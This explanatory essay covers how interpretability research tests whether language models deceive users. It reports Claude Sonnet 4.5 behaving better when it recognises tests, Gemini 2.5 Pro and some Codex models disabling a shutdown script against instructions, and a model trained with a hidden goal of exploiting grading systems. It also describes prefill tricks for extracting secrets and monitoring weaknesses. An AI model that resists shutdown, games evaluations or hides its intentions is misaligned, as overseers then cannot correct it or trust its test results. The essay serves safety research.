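AI companies have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, even without a full explanation of how it works. Suppose a company wants to know whether a particular model will deceive its users. Getting a date wrong by mistake isn't deception, so the company needs to know why the model makes false statements as well as how often.

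People who tie understanding to repair would ask the company to find a case of deception, remove its cause and show that the model is then honest in new situations. Researchers came close to this when they prevented broad misalignment by removing a few directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning. But a repair fixes only the faults that somebody has found. If the company trains the model until it passes every test for deception, the model may only have learned to pass the tests.

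An explanation at Marr's three levels would cover what the model achieves by making a false statement, how it represents the truth and the user's beliefs, and which parts of the network do this. It could distinguish lies from mistakes. But conflicting explanations can pass the same tests, and if only one of them involved deception, the company would not know whether the model was lying.

People who prefer to understand the training recipe would want to know that a given recipe and dataset can't produce a deceptive model. No theory of training can show this yet, and experts did not foresee how widely training on insecure code would affect a model's behavior.

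If understanding is compression, the company needs a short description from which anyone could work out that the model won't deceive people. High average faithfulness would not be enough, because if the model deceived one user in 100,000, the description "it never deceives anyone" would be very short and right 99.999 per cent of the time.

### Can anyone show that a model will never lie?

Suppose the company tests 1,000 conversations and finds no deception. If the true rate were 0.3 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.3 per cent. But a model that has a million conversations a day could still deceive people in nearly 3,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

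Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, hoped researchers would be able to support stronger claims, such as "a model will never lie". He pointed out that machine learning usually deals with average performance on familiar kinds of input, while safety depends on worst-case performance on unfamiliar ones. Researchers can't test every input, but if they had a complete list of a model's features, they might be able to check those instead.

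This is attractive because a list of features is far shorter than a list of possible inputs. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10^602 possible passages of 128 tokens. Anthropic found about 30 million features in one of its models, and a computer could check that many. But checking each feature separately would not be enough, because a lie may depend on several features together. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs, and there are far more combinations of three or more. The list would also have to be complete, because any missing feature might matter.

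Olah hoped that features would turn out to be organised, so that people could understand millions of them as they understand a large database, without reading every entry. He called this idea vague and highly speculative. In image networks, researchers had found families of features that differ only in something simple, such as the angle of a line. Features in language models seemed harder to sort because of superposition.

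He also favored starting with small parts of a network because claims about a small circuit are easier to check, and researchers could try to build larger claims out of them. A probe, by contrast, can seem to find a "dog head detector" in a layer that has only separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, because together these predict a dog's head well. A probe for deception might similarly respond to something that usually accompanies it, such as talk of secrets. Programmers rarely think about individual machine instructions, but they can go back to them when they need to know exactly what a program does.

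### Why Nanda's team changed course

In December 2025 Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer networks and would instead work on problems with measurable outcomes that might help people prepare for very powerful AI. The team thought that full understanding was still far away, that powerful AI might arrive fairly soon, and that partial understanding had already been useful. It didn't think that full understanding was impossible or that everyone should stop looking for it.

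The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a network's activations. A perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody could say how useful a small improvement to an imperfect one was.

The researchers learned more when they tested the autoencoders on practical tasks. Classifiers built from a few understandable features generally did not handle unfamiliar data better, although the researchers had expected them to. Attempts to remove particular knowledge from a model were also disappointing. Autoencoders did better in one comparison, on detecting personal information, but still lost when all the text was in English. They were most useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal signals for whether it can recall facts about a person or thing.

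Nanda's team came to think that networks have some clear structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messier rules that also affect performance. Lillicrap and Kording suspected something similar about Go. The team was willing to leave the tail unexplained if it could limit the damage the tail might do.

The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", which gives an objective result on today's models and tracks progress towards the real goal. Success at the task should make a sceptic more confident that the real goal is closer. Researchers can still explore freely, but the team suggests they stop after a fixed period, often about two weeks, and check whether they have found anything that passes such a test.

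### A model that recognised its tests

The team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic tested before releasing it in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to zero. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model's greater ability to recognise tests and choose the most ethical response. When a group led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic weakened this recognition by changing the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent.

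The group subtracted a steering vector, a direction in the activations associated with an idea. A common way to find one is to average the activations on texts that involve the idea and subtract the average on texts that don't. Suppose a model has only two activations, one that tracks whether it is in a test and another that makes it behave honestly. If they average (4, 3) in tests and (1, 1) in ordinary conversations, the steering vector is (3, 2). Subtracting it during a test gives (1, 1), which makes the model less aware of the test but also less honest.

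Any misbehaviour that followed might therefore come from the second change. Nanda's team raised a similar possibility about Sonnet 4.5 but didn't think it had happened. Researchers could check by subtracting the vector in conversations that the model doesn't take for tests. If the model behaved much worse there too, subtracting the vector would be doing more than keeping the model from recognising a test.

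Very little understanding of the model was enough to show that the score of zero was misleading. Lindsey's group did not have to trace how the model recognised tests, and a simple steering vector worked at least as well as autoencoder features. The situations were still artificial, though, so 8 per cent isn't the rate at which the model would misbehave with real users.

### When reading the model's reasoning is enough

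Nanda's team also investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model had to solve a series of math problems, and a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next one. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and it sometimes did so even after it had been asked to allow the shutdown.

The researchers read the reasoning that the model wrote before it acted. The model seemed to be confused by conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, though its behavior could have been an attempt at self-preservation. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

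In Marr's terms, the researchers had two computational-level explanations of the same behaviour, and they separated them by changing the instructions, without needing to examine any weights. But the explanation may not apply to other models. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction.

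Simple methods have done well on other tasks too. To extract information that a model has learned to keep secret, researchers can write the beginning of its answer, such as "My secret is", and let it continue. Nanda's team reports that this worked better than any other method it knew of. Methods that look inside a network therefore have to produce correct answers that simpler methods would miss.

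Deception is a likely place to find such cases, because a model that hides its intentions from users might also leave them out of its written reasoning. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" could do very well on easy examples and still miss every carefully planned lie.

### Searching for a planted fault

In a blind audit, one group of researchers deliberately gives a model a fault and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal, which was to exploit mistakes in the automated systems that grade models' answers during training. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with it.

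This is good evidence that access helps, but not that the teams needed to understand the network. The training data included a small number of obviously suspicious documents, so a team could make a lot of progress by searching the text cleverly. Sparse autoencoders helped some of the auditors, but nobody had to explain how the whole model worked.

The result also doesn't show how often auditors would find a fault that arose by accident. Finding nine out of ten planted faults would be reassuring if accidental faults were about as easy to find, but planting a fault may leave clues that ordinary training doesn't. If auditors find nothing in a new model, the model may have no faults or the auditors may have missed one.

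Blind audits are still a great improvement on Jonas and Kording's microprocessor test. The organisers know the answer, withhold it from the auditors, and can then check whether the auditors are right.

### Putting activations into words

Some newer tools use one language model to explain the activations of another. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces a written description of an activation. With an activation oracle, a researcher can ask questions about an activation, such as whether the model represents its situation as a test. These tools are much easier to use than a list of millions of features.

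But a fluent description may contain things that the activation does not. Suppose an activation represents an invented company and an unusually convenient chance to steal money. A language model describing this activation might itself infer that the situation is a test, and then report that the model being described suspects one. The developers of NLAs acknowledge that their tool could make such inferences, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a particular explanation. Davies and Khakzar's imaginary caption writer had the same problem.

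A small error rate can be a serious problem when the thing people are looking for is rare. Suppose that 20 activations out of 1,000 represent a suspicion of being tested. A tool correctly reports 18 of them, but also reports a suspicion in 5 per cent of the other 980, which is 49 cases. Only 18 of its 67 reports, or 27 per cent, are right. The tool would be useful for choosing what to investigate, but a company shouldn't treat any single report as proof.

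Researchers can test a tool's report about an activation by changing the activation. If it represents suspicion of a test, removing that signal should change the model's behavior in a predictable way. Seeing that change might confirm the report, but it wouldn't show how the tool produced it.

Olah worried more broadly about using AI to explain AI. If the model that writes the explanations can't be trusted, the audit may fail in the same situations as other safety methods that rely on AI. He accepted that people might need such help anyway, and suggested they could still verify the important parts themselves.

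### The case for understanding the whole network

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, thinks people have given up on full understanding too early. His first reason is that deeper understanding can distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour, for instance when a model might be secretly pursuing its own goals. He compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, where each value gives only a small clue and the programmer can easily form the wrong picture. A debugger, which shows what the program is doing at each step, often reveals several mistaken assumptions at once.

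The comparison to a debugger is incomplete. Jonas and Kording had this kind of view of their chip, but it was not enough to understand how the chip worked. A debugger helps programmers because they also have the program, with names for its variables and functions. Interpretability researchers still have to find the equivalent of those names.

Gao's second reason is that future AI may be very different from today's. Someone who fixes a program by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. If researchers know why a safety method works, they have a better chance of predicting when it will stop working.

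He also argues that progress on the ambitious approach can be measured. Researchers can write down when a feature should be active, replace its real activations with the ones their description predicts, and see whether the model still performs well. They can also swap activations between inputs that an explanation treats as equivalent. In the three-unit network, for example, if all that matters is whether exactly one input is on, then turning on only A should be equivalent to turning on only B. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. Gao sees this as a reason to work through gradually harder tests.

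As an example of progress, Gao compares two circuits for tasks of roughly similar difficulty. In 2022 researchers found a circuit that a language model uses to identify the indirect object of a sentence. It had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Circuits in the new sparse models need only about six channels and neurons. Gao admits the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. He hopes to make a model of GPT-1's ability understandable, and then use what people learn from it to do the same for GPT-2.

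One objection is that researchers can't be certain about even one question without showing that nothing elsewhere in the network changes the answer. Networks contain parts that take over when others are missing, and parts that work against the correct output. Researchers could settle for strong evidence instead of certainty, but then the ambitious approach starts to look like the pragmatic one.

### Do outcome measures displace understanding?

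One critic of the pragmatic approach says it confuses two ways of judging research, by whether people learned how a model works and by whether they improved a chosen result. Looking inside a model takes extra time and computing. If researchers have to compete with simpler methods on the result alone, only projects that improve it will survive, even if others taught people more. The critic thinks NLAs may fail on both counts, because nobody can trace their explanations to the activations and some may be false.

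This warning is fair for tasks such as reducing the rate of bad behaviour, but it applies less to tasks that require an explanation to make a correct prediction, which Nanda's team explicitly allows. The sparse-model team's correct prediction about long nested lists was a measurable success that depended on understanding. Blind audits can also test understanding, if searching the training data isn't enough to pass them.

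Researchers also need to compare a tool with simple methods before they recommend it to others. Without these comparisons, Nanda's team might have kept improving autoencoders for tasks where a steering vector works equally well.

Another objection is that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their discoveries, and would have done badly if they had considered only ideas likely to be useful within ten years. Nanda's team accepts that free exploration may sometimes lead to the most important discoveries, and its members disagree about how much of it the field needs. The team argues that many researchers already prefer exploration, so the next person to join the field would probably do more good by working on a practical problem. Others add that most progress comes from small improvements, which can greatly reduce a risk without removing it.

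Nobody has compared what the two strategies achieve given the same people and money. The examples so far don't clearly favour either one, since some of the tools pragmatic researchers now use came from the ambitious programme. Lindsey's group, which Nanda's team considers unusually successful, often explores an interesting behaviour with whatever methods seem promising and uses a task mainly as a final check. Researchers can therefore use measured outcomes to test a discovery without deciding in advance what to look for. The two-week limit is harder to defend for ideas that take years to become testable, though it makes more sense if powerful AI is likely to arrive soon.

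### What METR's judgement rested on

AI companies already make claims about whether their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It covers models that existed by 15 July, including an unreleased one that was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5. The argument combines several kinds of evidence:

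| Subject of the claim | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| What the models can do in secret | Strong covert capabilities are unlikely |
| Experience with earlier models | Severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed is unlikely |
| The training of the current models | It is somewhat unlikely to have produced such misalignment |
| Examination of the trained models | Such misalignment is unlikely |
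| Monitoring and other safeguards | They would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations |

Anthropic expressed less confidence in the argument from training than in the argument from examining the trained models, which fits the current state of theories of training.

METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed the argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that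 Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The review was fairly brief, and the three reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to block the review or remove parts of it. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

Their judgement does not answer the question about deception. A model may be too weak to cause a catastrophe but still able to lie to a customer. The argument that a model is safe because it is weak also becomes less convincing with each more capable model, even if the new model is no more likely to misbehave.

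Better tests of behaviour may not solve this. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment tests were, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Anthropic lists the same possibility among the limitations of its August argument.

Several kinds of evidence are much stronger together if they fail for different reasons. Suppose three methods each miss one dangerous model in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only one in 1,000. If they all fail because the model recognises that it is being tested, together they will still miss one in ten. Nanda's team thinks interpretability is especially valuable as a source of independent evidence. If so, an interpretability method could be worth having even if it were no more accurate than a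 simple test, as long as it caught dangerous models that the test missed.

Other people also need to be able to check the evidence. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on a company's tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. Cotra, who works for METR, thinks most companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She wants outside investigators to form hypotheses, test them in many ways and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Even a correct explanation would be much less useful to these investigators if only the company's staff could examine it.

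### What carries over to a new architecture?

Findings about particular weights are the least likely to last. The circuit that closes quotation marks in OpenAI's sparse model has nine connections, but nobody would expect the same nine connections in another network. Even networks that differ only in their random starting weights develop many different internal dimensions.

Some features may outlast the model they were found in. Olah points out that many image networks develop similar edge detectors, and that each shared feature gives researchers somewhere to start with a new model. If all features were shared, researchers could catalogue them, as the periodic table does for elements. If hardly any were, researchers would have to study a few important models and hope that these didn't change every year. Chen and Bonner's comparison of image networks suggests something in between, so a company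 studying deception in its own model can't assume that the relevant features are shared.

Methods often carry over to other networks better than the results they produce. Researchers can look for a steering vector in any network whose activations they can read and change, but they have to calculate a new vector for each network. Nanda's team thinks that most research on small or artificial models is valuable mainly because it shows which methods work.

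Some methods depend on the architecture, though. Reading a model's reasoning works only if the model writes it in words, and future models might do more of their reasoning in activations that they never turn into text. Nanda's team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but finds it hard to study because nobody knows what these models will look like. The team expects the first really dangerous systems to resemble today's language models. If so, methods that work only on current architectures may be enough for a while.

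Theories of training cover many networks at once, but they depend on assumptions about the architecture. For example, Saxe and colleagues' prediction that a linear network learns strong patterns first holds for two layers of weights but not for one. Anyone using this theory to predict how early a model would learn to deceive would have to check that it applies to that model's architecture.

An account of the task depends least on the network. Marr and Poggio's rules for stereo vision outlasted their first algorithm because they describe objects. A similar account of deception might start from the fact that a deliberate liar chooses words according to what the listener will believe. Researchers could test any new model by changing what it is told about a user's knowledge, keeping the facts the same, and checking whether it starts or stops making false statements. They would still have to find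 which parts of the new network were responsible.
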